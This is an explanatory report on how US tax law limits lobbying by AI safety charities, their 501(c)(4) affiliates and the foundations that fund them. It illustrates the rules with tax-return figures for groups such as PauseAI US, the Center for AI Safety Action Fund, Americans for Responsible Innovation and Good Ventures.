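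Organization X went over its lobbying limit in three years out of four. It spent $420,000 against combined limits of $355,000 and paid $16,250 in tax, but it kept its exemption because its spending was below the $532,500 ceiling. Organization W spent $470,000, well within its combined limits of $580,000. It lost its exemption because $220,000 of that went to grassroots lobbying, $2,500 more than the grassroots ceiling of $217,500.

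The examples make the tax look more like a fee than a punishment. A charity with a $1 million limit could spend $1.5 million on direct lobbying every year and pay $125,000 in tax each time without crossing the threshold for losing its tax-exempt status. The danger for an activist group is the grassroots limit, which is small and has its own threshold.

New charities have less leeway than the four-year rule suggests because they have fewer years to average. Organization Y became a charity in 1977, overspent from the start, and had lost its exemption by 1980. It could not lose its status for its first year's spending alone, but that spending still counted in the later totals. PauseAI US, which received its own charity status in December 2024, also has fewer years to average if it has made the election. A charity that loses its exemption this way can apply to get it back after one year if it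 shows that its most recent lobbying was within the ceiling and that it will not knowingly break the rule again.

### What the charities report

Form 990 has a single yes-or-no question that covers both lobbying and having a 501(h) election, so PauseAI US's answer of yes for 2024 doesn't show which test applies to it. That appears on Schedule C, an attachment to the return. Charities that have made the election complete Part II-A, where they compare their lobbying spending with their limits. The others complete Part II-B, which has no spending limits and covers lobbying methods, starting with the use of volunteers.

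Few charities choose the formula. Manny estimated in 2012 that fewer than 2 percent of those eligible had done so. Many of the rest never lobby and have no reason to file, and others wrongly believe that charities may not lobby at all.

PauseAI US would be well inside the overall limit. Its $21,752 lobbying program covered an employee in Washington, who met congressional staff and elected officials to ask for AI regulation and a pause. It also covered workshops, written material and videos that urged people to contact their representatives. The figure for tax purposes is higher because, according to Political Law Briefing, a charity must add a share of its overhead. If the group's $64,038 of management costs were spread evenly across its programs, the total would be about $31,000, still under two-thirds of the limit.

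It is less clear whether the group stayed within its grassroots limit. If it spent more than about $12,500 of that $31,000 on appeals to the public, it would owe tax on the excess. When a charity asks its own members to contact legislators, the request counts as direct lobbying, and the regulations treat people who give more than a nominal amount of time or money as members. The grassroots limit therefore applies to a social media post telling strangers to call Congress, but not to a workshop for regular volunteers.

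The Future of Life Institute had more to spend, but Siviq lists only $277,827 in fees to outside lobbyists for 2024, 28 percent of the $1 million the institute could have spent on lobbying under the election. The institute also paid the law firm Dentons $439,130 for "strategic and lobbying consulting", so it apparently did not class all of that work as lobbying. Staff time also counts toward the limit, but even if its policy director and its director of US policy had lobbied full time all year, their pay would have raised the total to only about $684,000, before overhead. Its $1.9 million advertising budget is a bigger risk, because an advertisement with a call to action on a bill would count against a grassroots limit of $250,000.

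The Center for AI Safety can do its heavier lobbying through its sister 501(c)(4), the Action Fund. According to Siviq, the Action Fund paid outside lobbyists $501,237 in 2024, about as much as the charity's entire lobbying allowance under the 501(h) election.

### Volunteers

Volunteers' hours count as lobbying under the substantial-part test but not under the election. Suppose a charity has three full-time employees and 200 volunteers, and each volunteer spends ten hours a year meeting or calling legislators. That is 2,000 hours, about one full-time job, so under the substantial-part test a quarter of the organization's working time has gone to lobbying even if the staff do none. Under the election, those hours involve no spending and use none of the limit. The regulation includes an example in which unpaid volunteers do a substantial amount of lobbying and the charity owes no tax and keeps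 its exemption.

PauseAI US nearly fits this description. Its donation page lists more than 50 local groups in 25 states, 194 meetings with lawmakers, and over 5,000 calls and emails to them. Those totals cover its whole history, but they are large for an organization that had three employees in 2024. Of all the AI safety charities, it had the strongest case for making the election.

The exemption covers only unpaid time. If the charity pays a volunteer's train fare to the state capitol for a meeting about a bill, the fare counts as lobbying spending, as does the pay of the employee who writes the script for the volunteers' calls. Even so, a volunteer campaign is a very cheap way to lobby, and Manny concludes that a charity that chooses its methods well can lobby "almost without limitation" under the election.

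### Ballot measures and the California child-safety proposal

In about half the states, citizens can put a proposed law to a popular vote. Asking people to vote for such a measure is direct lobbying, so a charity can spend its whole lobbying limit on it. The Center for AI Safety could spend up to $508,000 asking Californians to vote for an AI law, but only $127,000 asking them to write to their state senators about an identical bill. The measure counts as specific legislation once its backers start collecting signatures, so a charity's spending on the petition drive also counts toward its limit.

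California nearly provided a test case. In late 2025, OpenAI and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media proposed rival 2026 ballot measures on how AI chatbots should treat children, and in January 2026 they merged them. Critics distrusted a safety law that the regulated company had helped write, and the dispute widened when child-safety groups learned who was behind a coalition that had asked for their support.

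The fullest criticism comes second-hand from Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*, which retells reporting by the San Francisco Standard. In this account, lawyers working for OpenAI founded the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which asked nonprofits across the country to endorse child-safety policies without telling them about OpenAI's role. The policies resembled California legislation that OpenAI had backed and that Wilkins says would have protected AI companies from liability. At least two organizations withdrew their support when they found out. Josh Golin, the director of the nonprofit FairPlay for Kids, had already declined to join for the same reason. Wilkins is openly hostile to OpenAI and one of the main quotations is anonymous, but Golin spoke on the record.

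The lobbying limit has almost no bearing on that dispute. Adding a charity's name to a list of supporters takes about an hour of staff time, a trivial expense under the election. The limit also does not restrain OpenAI. Wilkins puts the company's lobbying at about $3 million in 2025, three times the most that any charity could spend under the election without paying tax, and a statewide measure in California usually costs its backers many millions more. A charity will probably influence such a campaign by lending its reputation, which is what the coalition was asking for, so it is worth finding out who is paying before signing.

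### The $1 million cap

The formula reaches the $1 million cap at $17 million, allowing $225,000 for the first $1.5 million plus 5 percent of the next $15.5 million. Congress set these figures in 1976 and has never adjusted them for inflation. A million dollars then was worth well over $5 million in today's money.

Inflation has also narrowed the lower bands, so a charity now reaches the 5 percent rate with a much smaller real budget. If Congress had indexed the whole scale, the Center for AI Safety's limit would be about $1.1 million instead of $508,000, and the Future of Life Institute's limit for 2025 would be a little over $3 million. PauseAI US's limit would not change, because it already gets the top rate on every dollar.

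The vague test can allow the largest charities to lobby more. The two approaches allow the same amount at $20 million of spending, and above that, 5 percent of spending exceeds the $1 million cap. Five percent of the Future of Life Institute's 2025 spending is $2.3 million, so a charity of that size might prefer to rely on the 1955 ruling. But it would give up clear definitions, its volunteers' lobbying would count toward the limit, and it would risk its exemption by relying on a percentage that the IRS has never accepted.

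Manny would prefer to let public charities lobby without limit, while keeping the penalty tax on private foundations. She argues that legislators benefit from hearing from charities and that the present limits are too confusing and too easy to avoid to achieve much. As a distant second choice, she would fix the formula by removing the cap and the sliding scale, ending the separate treatment of grassroots lobbying, and making the formula the default so that charities no longer have to opt in.

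The case against removing the cap starts from the tax subsidy for lobbying. A company cannot deduct its lobbying costs, but a donor to a charity can deduct a gift that pays for lobbying within the limit. Without a cap, even at the 5 percent rate, a hospital system that spends $5 billion a year could put $250 million of tax-favored money into lobbying. The subsidy would also go to causes that rich donors choose. The Lightcone Foundation, a related organization, supplied 99 percent of the Future of Life Institute's revenue in 2025. At a flat 20 percent with no cap, the institute could have spent $9.2 million on lobbying that year.

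Indexing the cap avoids most of this objection. It would restore the balance that Congress struck in 1976 while still limiting the hospital system to less than $6 million. But it would not change much for AI safety groups soon, because the Future of Life Institute is the only one of these three charities large enough to reach the cap, and its reported lobbying fees for 2024 were far below it.

Under an exception for self-defense, a charity that has made the election can talk to legislators about bills affecting its own existence, powers or tax status without using its lobbying allowance. The exception would probably cover a bill to change the lobbying limit. It does not cover appeals to the public, so an advertisement urging readers to call Congress about the limit would be grassroots lobbying.

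## The Center for AI Safety Action Fund: pairing a charity with a lobbying organization

The Center for AI Safety, a charity, and its Action Fund, a 501(c)(4), share a purpose but are separate legal entities with separate accounts. In 2024 the Fund paid outside lobbyists almost as much as the charity's limit for all lobbying under the 501(h) election, which was about $508,000. The payments were only a fifth of the Fund's budget.

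### What the Action Fund spent in 2024

The Action Fund dates from July 2023. According to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, it raised $718,870 and spent $139,139 that year, while it worked on getting its tax status and finding donors. In 2024 it raised $3,577,153 and spent $2,394,762, according to its electronic IRS return, whose data Civic Intelligence reproduces on its Siviq website. Siviq's 2023 totals match Cause IQ's.

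| Action Fund spending, 2024 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Other outside services | $765,098 | 32% |
| Staff pay and benefits | $570,202 | 24% |
| Outside lobbyists | $501,237 | 21% |
| Legal fees | $476,914 | 20% |
| Everything else | $81,311 | 3% |

If the charity had hired the same lobbyists, it would have had about $7,000 of its lobbying limit left for the year. If it had taken on all of the Fund's work, its spending would have risen to about $9.55 million and its lobbying limit to about $628,000. After paying the lobbyists, it would have had about $127,000 for all other lobbying costs, less than half of what the Fund paid its executive director, Varun Krovi.

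The Fund booked $454,641 of its legal fees as program spending and only $22,273 as management, so the lawyers probably worked mostly on policy rather than compliance. In 2024 the Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to adopt safety plans. In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill by proposing it to a legislator and helping to get it passed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. For a charity, the cost of drafting and promoting such a bill would count as lobbying.

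Besides lobbying, the Fund's $2.39 million paid for research, workshops and conferences, which a charity can fund without limit. The Fund reported no campaign activity for 2024.

### Keeping the two organizations separate

Most of the practical rules for such a pair follow from the Supreme Court's 1983 requirement that records show that deductible gifts do not pay for lobbying. A charity may subsidize its affiliate's lobbying only up to the amount it could spend on lobbying itself. The affiliate, a 501(c)(4), can give to the charity like any other donor.

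Each organization needs its own incorporation papers, taxpayer number, bank account, budget, tax return, board and board minutes. The same people may sit on both boards, but lawyers usually advise having some directors who sit on only one, so that somebody can negotiate for each side.

Many charities share employees with their paired 501(c)(4)s. Suppose a policy analyst on a charity's payroll costs $120,000 a year and spends 30 percent of her hours on the 501(c)(4)'s bills. The 501(c)(4) owes the charity $36,000, plus the same share of her desk, computer and other overhead. She should fill in time sheets as she works, because an estimate made at the end of the year is weak evidence of how she spent her hours. A written cost-sharing agreement should set prices at fair value and say when payment is due. If the 501(c)(4) pays a year late, the charity has in effect given it an interest-free loan.

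The Action Fund and the charity list the same address, Suite 1501 at 555 Montgomery Street in San Francisco, according to the Fund's return and Benevity's *CENTER FOR ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE SAFETY INC*. The Fund reported $17,540 in occupancy costs for 2024, or about $365 a month for each of its four employees, so it was probably paying for part of an office.

Dan Hendrycks founded and directs the charity and is also the Fund's president. The Fund reported that he worked five hours a week without pay. The charity paid its executive director about $321,000 that year, according to Lucido's *Center for AI Safety Inc*. At that salary, five hours of a 40-hour week would be worth about $40,000 a year. If Hendrycks worked for the Fund during hours that the charity paid for, the charity should have billed the Fund or treated the time as a gift, but the Fund owed nothing if he worked in his own time.

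The Fund also received donated services and facilities worth $98,798. Form 990 leaves such donations out of income and spending, so they appear only in the reconciliation of the Fund's return with its audited accounts. The donor could be the charity, a law firm working for free, or someone else. Even if the charity donated all of it and all of it supported lobbying, that would have used only about a fifth of the charity's $508,000.

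A charity builds its supporter list with tax-deductible donations, so a 501(c)(4) that wants to use the list for an appeal about a bill should rent it at the market price or trade a list of equal value for it.

Websites are harder to divide, because readers rarely notice who owns a page. According to Center for AI Safety (2025), the charity operates the main website, which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund listed as its own on its tax return. The Fund has a separate site on a subdomain of the charity's, where it identifies itself as a 501(c)(4). The label matters because a page on the charity's site urging readers to call their senators about a bill would be the charity's lobbying. The Fund reported paying $4,953 for a website in 2024.

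Donors need to know which organization they are giving to. A 501(c)(4) that normally takes in more than $100,000 a year must state in its appeals that gifts are not deductible. The Action Fund told the IRS that it had not solicited non-deductible gifts, although it received $3.5 million of them. That answer can be correct, because the rule covers letters and calls only if they belong to a campaign that approaches more than ten people in a year. A group with a few large donors may never have run such a campaign.

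### The question about related organizations

The Action Fund answered no to line 34 of Form 990, "Was the organization related to any tax-exempt or taxable entity?" The IRS uses "related" in a narrow sense that depends mostly on control, so the answer looks odd to anyone who knows the two groups.

One nonprofit controls another if it can appoint or remove a majority of the other's directors, or if its own directors, officers, employees or agents make up a majority of the other's board. Two organizations are also related if the same people control both. Sharing an address, a name, a website or a president is not enough to make them related.

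The Action Fund had two voting directors in 2024 and counted one of them as independent. Hendrycks was the only unpaid person among the three it listed, so the two directors were probably Hendrycks and a paid employee. Hendrycks would then hold half the votes, not a majority. The Fund also reported that no outside person or organization could appoint its directors or had to approve its decisions. On those facts the answer is defensible, but it would change if the employee left the board and someone from the charity's staff took the seat.

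In another answer, however, the Fund reported that its accounts were part of a consolidated audit, which combines the finances of two or more organizations. Accountants normally consolidate finances when one organization controls another and has a financial interest in it. The IRS uses a different test, so both answers can be right, but the charity would be wise to prepare a written explanation.

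The answer affects how much the public can learn. An organization that answers yes must name its related organizations on Schedule R and report its dealings with them, including shared employees, offices and mailing lists. It must also report what those organizations pay its officers. Because the Action Fund answered no, its return shows zero for Hendrycks's pay from related organizations. Answering yes would also have affected its count of independent directors, since a director who draws a salary from a related organization is not independent.

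### When a charity gives money to its affiliate

A charity may make grants to its own 501(c)(4), but only for activities the charity could lawfully fund directly. The grants can never fund campaign work, so the grant agreement should forbid that use.

The simplest grant is restricted to charitable work other than lobbying, such as a conference on AI risks. The agreement should name the project and require the 501(c)(4) to account for the money separately, report on it and return whatever it does not spend. The grant then uses none of the charity's lobbying allowance.

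The charity may also openly fund lobbying. A grant to hire a lobbyist for a Senate bill counts as direct lobbying by the charity.

Unrestricted grants are riskier than restricted ones. If a charity has made the 501(h) election, Treasury rules count an unrestricted grant first as grassroots lobbying, up to the amount the recipient spent on grassroots lobbying that year, and then as direct lobbying, up to the amount it spent on direct lobbying.

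Suppose the Center for AI Safety made the election and gave the Action Fund $300,000 for general support, and the Fund spent $150,000 on grassroots appeals and $501,237 on direct lobbying. The whole grant would count as lobbying by the charity, and half of it as grassroots lobbying. The grant would fit within the charity's $508,000 lobbying limit, but the grassroots half would exceed the $127,000 grassroots limit by $23,000, and the charity would owe $5,750 in tax. Restricting the grant to workshops would avoid the tax.

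The Action Fund's spending from its own donors' money does not count toward the charity's lobbying limit, however closely the two groups cooperate, because the shared limit for groups under common control covers only 501(c)(3) organizations.

Outsiders can partly check these grants. A charity that gives more than $5,000 to another US organization must name the recipient on Schedule I of its tax return. If the recipient is a related 501(c)(4), the charity must also report the transfer on Schedule R. The recipient's return is less useful because the IRS removes donors' names from the public copy.

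### Americans for Responsible Innovation and its charity

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies Congress and the executive branch on AI policy, formed its two organizations in the opposite order. ARI began in 2023 as a 501(c)(4), and its sister charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation (CRI), followed in 2024. ARI's *Informing the Conversation on AI Policy* assigns lobbying, advocacy and political activities to ARI, and issue promotion, policy research and education to CRI. The two may share resources under a formal legal agreement, and each spends its donations only on its own activities.

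Their 2024 tax returns, which Siviq republishes, show that the work was less clearly divided between them. ARI spent $2.59 million, including $467,500 for two outside lobbying firms and $542,431 for policy research and analysis, much of which a charity could probably have funded. CRI had no employees and spent $954,332, of which $935,000 was a single grant to the Aspen Institute, a charity in Washington. In its first year, CRI mainly received deductible gifts and passed some of them on.

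The oversight CRI describes for that grant is a good model for any restricted grant. CRI says it reviewed the proposal to make sure the money would go only to charitable purposes, and that its representatives then attended the events the grant paid for.

At the end of 2024, CRI had about $2.6 million in cash and savings. ARI had about $265,000, enough for roughly five weeks at its 2024 rate of spending, but it also had $3.1 million in pledges, so it was not about to close. If a pledge had come late, tax rules would have limited CRI's ability to cover ARI's payroll. CRI reported no lobbying and no 501(h) election for 2024, so the vague substantial-part test would have applied to anything it gave ARI for lobbying. With the election, CRI could have given ARI about $168,000 for lobbying.

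ARI owed CRI $110,283 at the end of the year, and neither return gives the reason. Such debts are normal when two organizations share costs, but the charity has to collect them.

Both groups said they had no related organizations, an answer that is harder to defend here. Brad Carson was president of both. ARI counted two of its three voting directors as independent. Those two were probably Carson and the treasurer, Thomas Adelson, since neither was paid, so the third was probably a paid employee. If that employee was Eric Gastfriend, the executive director of both groups, then he and Carson were two of ARI's three directors and also officers of CRI, and the groups would be related under the IRS's overlap test.

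A second organization can also run into the public support test. On CRI's return, only 26 percent of its 2024 support counted as public, below the usual one-third. New charities have five years before the test applies. A pair that depends on the same few donors therefore has to find smaller donors for its charity or rely on the looser test.

ARI has added a third organization, ARI PAC, which filed a report with the Federal Election Commission covering its finances for part of May and June 2026 (ARI PAC, 2026). A 501(c)(4) may pay the running costs of its own PAC, but the PAC's gifts to federal candidates must come from voluntary contributions, mostly from the organization's members and senior staff.

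### Groups that work through one organization

Encode began as a youth movement and now lobbies for AI laws in Washington and the states. It operates through a 501(c)(4), according to congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation*. Encode reports that it formally sponsored SB 53, California's 2025 AI transparency law, and helped pass similar laws in New York and Illinois. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, was the Action Fund's senior policy counsel in 2024.

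Encode's recent state campaigns show most clearly how much freedom a 501(c)(4) has. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026), a critical account by a conservative outlet, reports that Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, days before he introduced an AI safety bill. A charity would have risked its tax exemption by making that gift. Utah allows corporate gifts to state candidates, but federal law would have barred Encode from giving the money to a candidate for Congress. Encode also commissioned a poll and used it in a mass texting campaign that urged Utah voters to press their representatives. This is grassroots lobbying, which quickly uses up a small charity's lobbying allowance.

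Encode lists several foundations among its supporters, including the Heising-Simons Foundation and the Archewell Foundation. A private foundation can fund a 501(c)(4) only for charitable work and must supervise the grant. An advocacy group with foundation donors must therefore either account strictly for that money or have a charity that can receive it.

The Secure AI Project, which promotes laws requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, is another 501(c)(4). Its first return, reproduced in Civic Intelligence's *Secure AI Project*, shows that it raised $195,025 in 2024, spent nothing, and had an unpaid chief executive. The return includes Schedule A, which charities use to show that they have enough public support and which a 501(c)(4) does not need. This may be only a preparer's mistake, since the group otherwise filed as a 501(c)(4).

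By January 2026 the Secure AI Project was hiring lobbyists in Nebraska, from the same law firm as Encode and within days of Encode's hiring. The two groups had spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying there by mid-March. No tax rule requires two independent 501(c)(4)s to lobby separately, though the Examiner presents this cooperation as suspicious.

Some groups remain charities because they do little that counts as lobbying. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, is one of the oldest organizations concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) reports $6.5 million of spending in 2024 on research and public communication, including papers on testing AI systems and on verifying international agreements about AI. With that budget, it could spend about $475,000 on lobbying under the election.

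Much of what MIRI wants is an international agreement, and the Treasury treats a treaty that needs Senate approval as specific legislation only once the president's representatives begin to negotiate it. Until then, a charity can argue for a treaty on advanced AI without using its lobbying allowance.

Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior and shows the results to policymakers, is also a charity. Showing policymakers these results is not lobbying unless Palisade takes a position on a bill.

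The table gives the 2024 figures from the groups' returns, with the Center for AI Safety's taken from Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*.

| Organization | Legal form | Raised | Spent | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Charity | $10.2 million | $7.2 million | Research and training of researchers |
| Its Action Fund | 501(c)(4) | $3.58 million | $2.39 million | Lobbying and sponsoring bills |
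| Center for Responsible Innovation | Charity | $4.63 million | $0.95 million | Education for policymakers |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 501(c)(4) | $5.24 million | $2.59 million | Lobbying and policy research |
| Secure AI Project | 501(c)(4) | $0.20 million | $0 | State and federal advocacy |
| MIRI | Charity | $1.5 million | $6.5 million | Research and public communication |

### What a second organization costs a small group

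The government's fees are small. The IRS charges $600 to review a standard charity application and $50 for the notice that a new 501(c)(4) must file within 60 days of forming. Running the second organization costs more. In 2024 the Action Fund spent about $44,700 on overhead, made up of $15,222 for accounting, $7,208 for insurance and $22,273 for legal work it classed as management. CRI managed on $4,332 in its first, partial year, but it had no staff and made one grant.

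A second organization with the Action Fund's overhead would have cost 18 percent of what PauseAI US spent in 2024, more than the group spent on all its lobbying, including overhead. One with costs closer to CRI's would have cost less than 2 percent, but a group that lobbies every week cannot run its lobbying arm as a shell. The group's employees would also have to keep time sheets. If three people each spent ten minutes a day recording hours and sorting expenses, that would take about 120 hours a year, or three weeks of one person's work.

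PauseAI US would have gained little from adding a 501(c)(4), because its lobbying would have fit under the overall limit of the 501(h) election. A 501(c)(4) would have been worth the trouble only if the group wanted to endorse candidates or spend far more on public appeals about bills. For most groups of its size, filing the one-page 501(h) election form is the better first step.

A second organization makes more financial sense as a group grows. A charity that spends $2 million has a lobbying limit of $250,000, which two Washington lobbying firms can use up in a year. ARI's two firms cost it $240,000 and $227,500. For a charity of that size, $45,000 for a second organization is a modest price if it has donors who will give to that organization without a deduction.

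## Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving: what foundation money may pay for

A 501(c)(4) needs donors who will give without a deduction, but the largest pool of AI safety money is mostly in a form that makes this impossible. Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, keep most of their philanthropic money in a private foundation, which had $7.94 billion in assets in June 2024, according to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* shows that the 501(c)(4) the couple help direct had $41.2 million at the end of that year. The foundation had more than 190 times as much, but only the 501(c)(4)'s money could go to a lobbying campaign.

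### The tax on foundation lobbying

The 1969 penalty tax on foundations' lobbying is in section 4945 of the tax code, which Missouri Southern State University reproduces. The section taxes five kinds of foundation spending:

- lobbying;
- influencing a specific election, or running a voter registration drive, with an exception for nonpartisan groups that work in at least five states;
- grants to individuals for travel or study, unless the IRS has approved the selection procedure;
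- grants to organizations other than public charities, unless the foundation supervises how they spend the money;
- anything without a charitable purpose.

The foundation owes 20 percent of the taxable amount. A manager who agreed to the spending, knowing that it was taxable, owes 5 percent, up to $10,000. If the foundation does not correct the spending in time, mainly by recovering as much of the money as it can, it owes a further 100 percent. A manager who refuses to agree to the correction owes 50 percent, up to $20,000.

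If a foundation spends $150,000 on lobbyists for an AI bill, it owes $30,000 in tax, and a director who knowingly approved the payment owes $7,500. If the foundation then makes no attempt to recover the money, it owes another $150,000. According to the IRS, a director who relied on a lawyer's reasoned written opinion owes nothing, so foundations have a reason to ask a lawyer before making an unusual grant.

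Unlike a charity that has made the 501(h) election, a foundation has no lobbying allowance, and the 100 percent tax makes it very expensive to pay the 20 percent tax and keep funding lobbying.

### Expenditure responsibility

A private foundation can give to a public charity without closely tracking how the money is spent. If it gives to a 501(c)(4), a company or another private foundation, it must exercise "expenditure responsibility", a set of duties that the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* describes.

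Before making a grant, the foundation looks into the recipient's history and managers. According to Alliance for Justice's *Can a Private Foundation Make a Grant to a Non-Public Charity?* (2024), a foundation can skip further inquiry if it has funded the same managers before and they kept to the terms. An officer of the recipient then signs an agreement to spend the money only on the stated purpose, return any money left over, keep records, make its books available to the foundation and report every year. The agreement must also prohibit using the grant for lobbying, elections or voter registration drives. The foundation reports the grant to the IRS on its tax return.

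Failing at any of these steps makes the whole grant taxable, even if the recipient spent all of it properly. In a 1977 ruling, the IRS taxed a foundation that had left a grant off its annual return, even though it later filed an amended return that included the grant.

The rules are more lenient when the recipient misuses a grant. A foundation need not verify the recipient's reports unless it has reason to doubt them. According to Alliance for Justice, a foundation that follows the procedure owes no tax however the recipient spends the money. The IRS adds the condition that once a foundation learns a recipient has diverted funds, it must take reasonable steps to recover them and withhold further payments.

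Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation* for the year to June 2023 lists each supervised grant with its purpose, the amount spent so far, any diversion of funds and the dates of the recipient's reports. One entry is a $475,676 grant to the Animal Justice Canada Legislative Fund to improve farm animal welfare. The recipients were mainly foreign groups, and some were US companies and foundations. Good Ventures reported no cash transfers that year to 501(c)(4)s or other US tax-exempt groups that are not charities, although it could legally have paid for a 501(c)(4)'s research.

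### How foundation money can reach a charity that lobbies

Section 4945 lets foundations support public charities that lobby, but does not let them earmark grants for lobbying. Under the regulations, a grant is earmarked if the foundation and the charity have agreed, in writing or orally, to use it for lobbying.

The simplest grant is general support. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012) gives an example in which a charity tells a foundation that it lobbies a state legislature on mental health law, and the foundation makes it an unrestricted grant. The foundation owes no tax even if the charity spends the grant on that lobbying. This is true whether or not the charity has made the 501(h) election. The foundation is also safe if the charity later loses its exemption for lobbying too much, as long as the foundation does not control the charity and had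 not learned that the IRS was acting against it.

A foundation's grant to a particular project can be as large as the non-lobbying part of the project's budget. The foundation can rely on the budget the charity supplies unless it has reason to doubt the figures.

The law does not require a clause forbidding lobbying in either kind of grant, as the IRS (2004) confirmed in a letter to a charity that teaches other charities about lobbying. Alliance for Justice's *The Project Grant Rule* (2023) calls the contrary view a popular belief. The clause is required only when the recipient is not a public charity. A foundation that adds it anyway restricts the charity more than the law requires. A charity whose funders all do this cannot use any of its lobbying allowance until it finds other money.

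Foundations may also pay directly for policy work that falls outside the tax definition of lobbying, such as a balanced study of a pending AI bill or efforts to influence regulators.

If a charity later uses a foundation-funded report for grassroots lobbying, the report's cost may count as lobbying for the charity. The foundation still owes no tax on the grant unless it made the grant mainly for lobbying, or knew or should have known that the charity was preparing the report mainly for that purpose.

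### Two foundations and a $1 million project

Suppose a charity budgets $1 million for a one-year project on AI incident reporting, with $850,000 for research, events and public education and $150,000 for lobbying. Foundation A and Foundation B may each give up to $850,000, because the regulation counts only grants "by the same private foundation" toward the ceiling.

| Foundation A gives | Foundation B gives | Taxable amount | Tax at 20 percent |
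|---|---|---|---|
| $850,000 | $150,000 | None | None |
| $500,000 | $500,000 | None | None |
| $900,000 | $100,000 | $50,000, for Foundation A | $10,000 |
| $1,000,000 | Nothing | $150,000, for Foundation A | $30,000 |

In the first two rows, foundations pay for the whole project, including the lobbying, and owe nothing. This looks like a loophole, since $150,000 of their money must have paid for lobbying however it is counted. The charity that wrote to the IRS raised a similar case, in which the proposal listed only other private foundations as sources of money. The IRS answered that a foundation need not consider who else is paying. The letter is general information, not a binding ruling, but it follows the wording of the regulation.

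The arrangement fails if anyone assigns the lobbying to a particular funder. If Foundation B agreed that its $150,000 was for the lobbyists, the whole grant would be taxable. The charity should send both foundations the same budget and ask each to support the whole project.

The charity still has its own lobbying limit. If it has made the 501(h) election and spends $1 million a year, it can spend $175,000 on lobbying, so the project would leave it $25,000 for other lobbying.

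Legislative work is hard to budget because nobody knows a year ahead when a bill will move. If the charity spends $250,000 on lobbying, neither foundation owes tax for that year, but both now have a reason to distrust its next budget. In one of the regulation's examples, a charity budgeted $50,000 a year for lobbying in a three-year project costing $100,000 a year, but spent $90,000 on lobbying in the first year. Its funder knew this and still paid the second installment of $40,000, and the charity again spent $90,000 on lobbying. Only $10,000 of that year's project spending was not lobbying, so the remaining $30,000 of the installment was taxable.

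For a grant lasting several years, a foundation may compare either its actual payments or an equal yearly share of the grant with each year's budget for work other than lobbying, provided it uses the same method throughout. The equal-share method helps a charity that wants most of its money early. In another example, a foundation made a three-year grant of $300,000 and paid $200,000 of it in the first year, when the project had only $190,000 of work other than lobbying. The foundation owed no tax, because an equal share of the grant was $100,000 a year.

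### The organizations behind Coefficient Giving

Tuna and Moskovitz give through several organizations with overlapping boards. Most of the staff work for Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It is a limited liability company (LLC), an ordinary business form with no tax exemption. Its staff investigate and recommend grants, but other entities make them. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, those entities are the Good Ventures Foundation, donor-advised funds, a public charity named Coefficient Giving Advisors, and the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) formerly named the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. A separate nonprofit, Coefficient Giving Research, employs most of the researchers.

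The structure dates from June 2017, when the organization separated from the charity evaluator GiveWell. Holden Karnofsky, its leader at the time, explained in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* (Karnofsky, 2017) that a private foundation would have made gifts toward its operating costs deductible but limited the time staff could spend on opportunities outside 501(c)(3)s. The LLC gave up the deduction on those costs, a fairly small amount, and kept its staff free to recommend grants of any kind. Karnofsky expected most grants to keep coming from foundations and donor-advised funds, which would preserve the deduction on those.

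Open Philanthropy says that Good Ventures has no employees and relies on the LLC's staff. So the same adviser can decide that an AI policy group needs unrestricted money for lobbying and send the recommendation to the Action Fund instead of the foundation.

| Who pays | General support for a charity | A grant earmarked for lobbying | General support for a 501(c)(4) | Campaign spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
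| Good Ventures, a private foundation | Yes | Only at the price of the tax | No, only supervised grants for charitable work | No |
| Coefficient Giving Advisors, a public charity | Yes | Yes, within its own lobbying limit | Only if the terms exclude campaign work, and within its lobbying limit | No |
| A donor-advised fund | Yes | Only if the charity holding the account agrees, and within that charity's limit | No, only supervised grants for charitable work | No |
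| The Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if this is not its primary activity |
| Tuna or Moskovitz personally | Yes | Yes, without a deduction | Yes, without a deduction | Yes |

Good Ventures and the Action Fund acknowledge their connection, unlike the Center for AI Safety and its sister organization. Good Ventures reported on its tax return that the two were under common control. An unrestricted grant from the foundation to the Action Fund would still be taxable.

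The Action Fund may now have a sister organization. AI Analytics' *Open Philanthropy Policy Fund*, a copy of IRS data, lists another 501(c)(4) at the same Palo Alto address. The new group's IRS ruling is dated January 2026, and no finances are on record yet.

### Where the AI grants came from

Good Ventures gave the Center for AI Safety two general support grants in the year to June 2023, of $5,160,000 and $4,025,729. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* dates the larger award to November 2022. Because the grants were unrestricted, the charity could spend some of the money on lobbying without Good Ventures owing any tax.

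If the charity had used the whole $9.2 million in a single year, it could have spent at most about $609,000 of it, or less than 7 percent, on lobbying under the 501(h) election.

In 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended $3 million over two years for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the 501(c)(4) that lobbies Congress on AI policy. The Action Fund paid the grant. Grantable's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* reproduces the fund's 2024 tax return, which lists $2,948,728 to ARI for general support. The $51,272 difference is probably an accounting discount for a payment due in the second year. ARI could spend the whole grant on lobbying, so it could pay for nearly five times as much lobbying as the $9.2 million for the Center for AI Safety. The grant was more than half of what ARI raised in 2024.

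Good Ventures could not have made that grant without paying tax. It could have funded ARI's policy research under a signed agreement that required annual reports, but not ARI's lobbyists.

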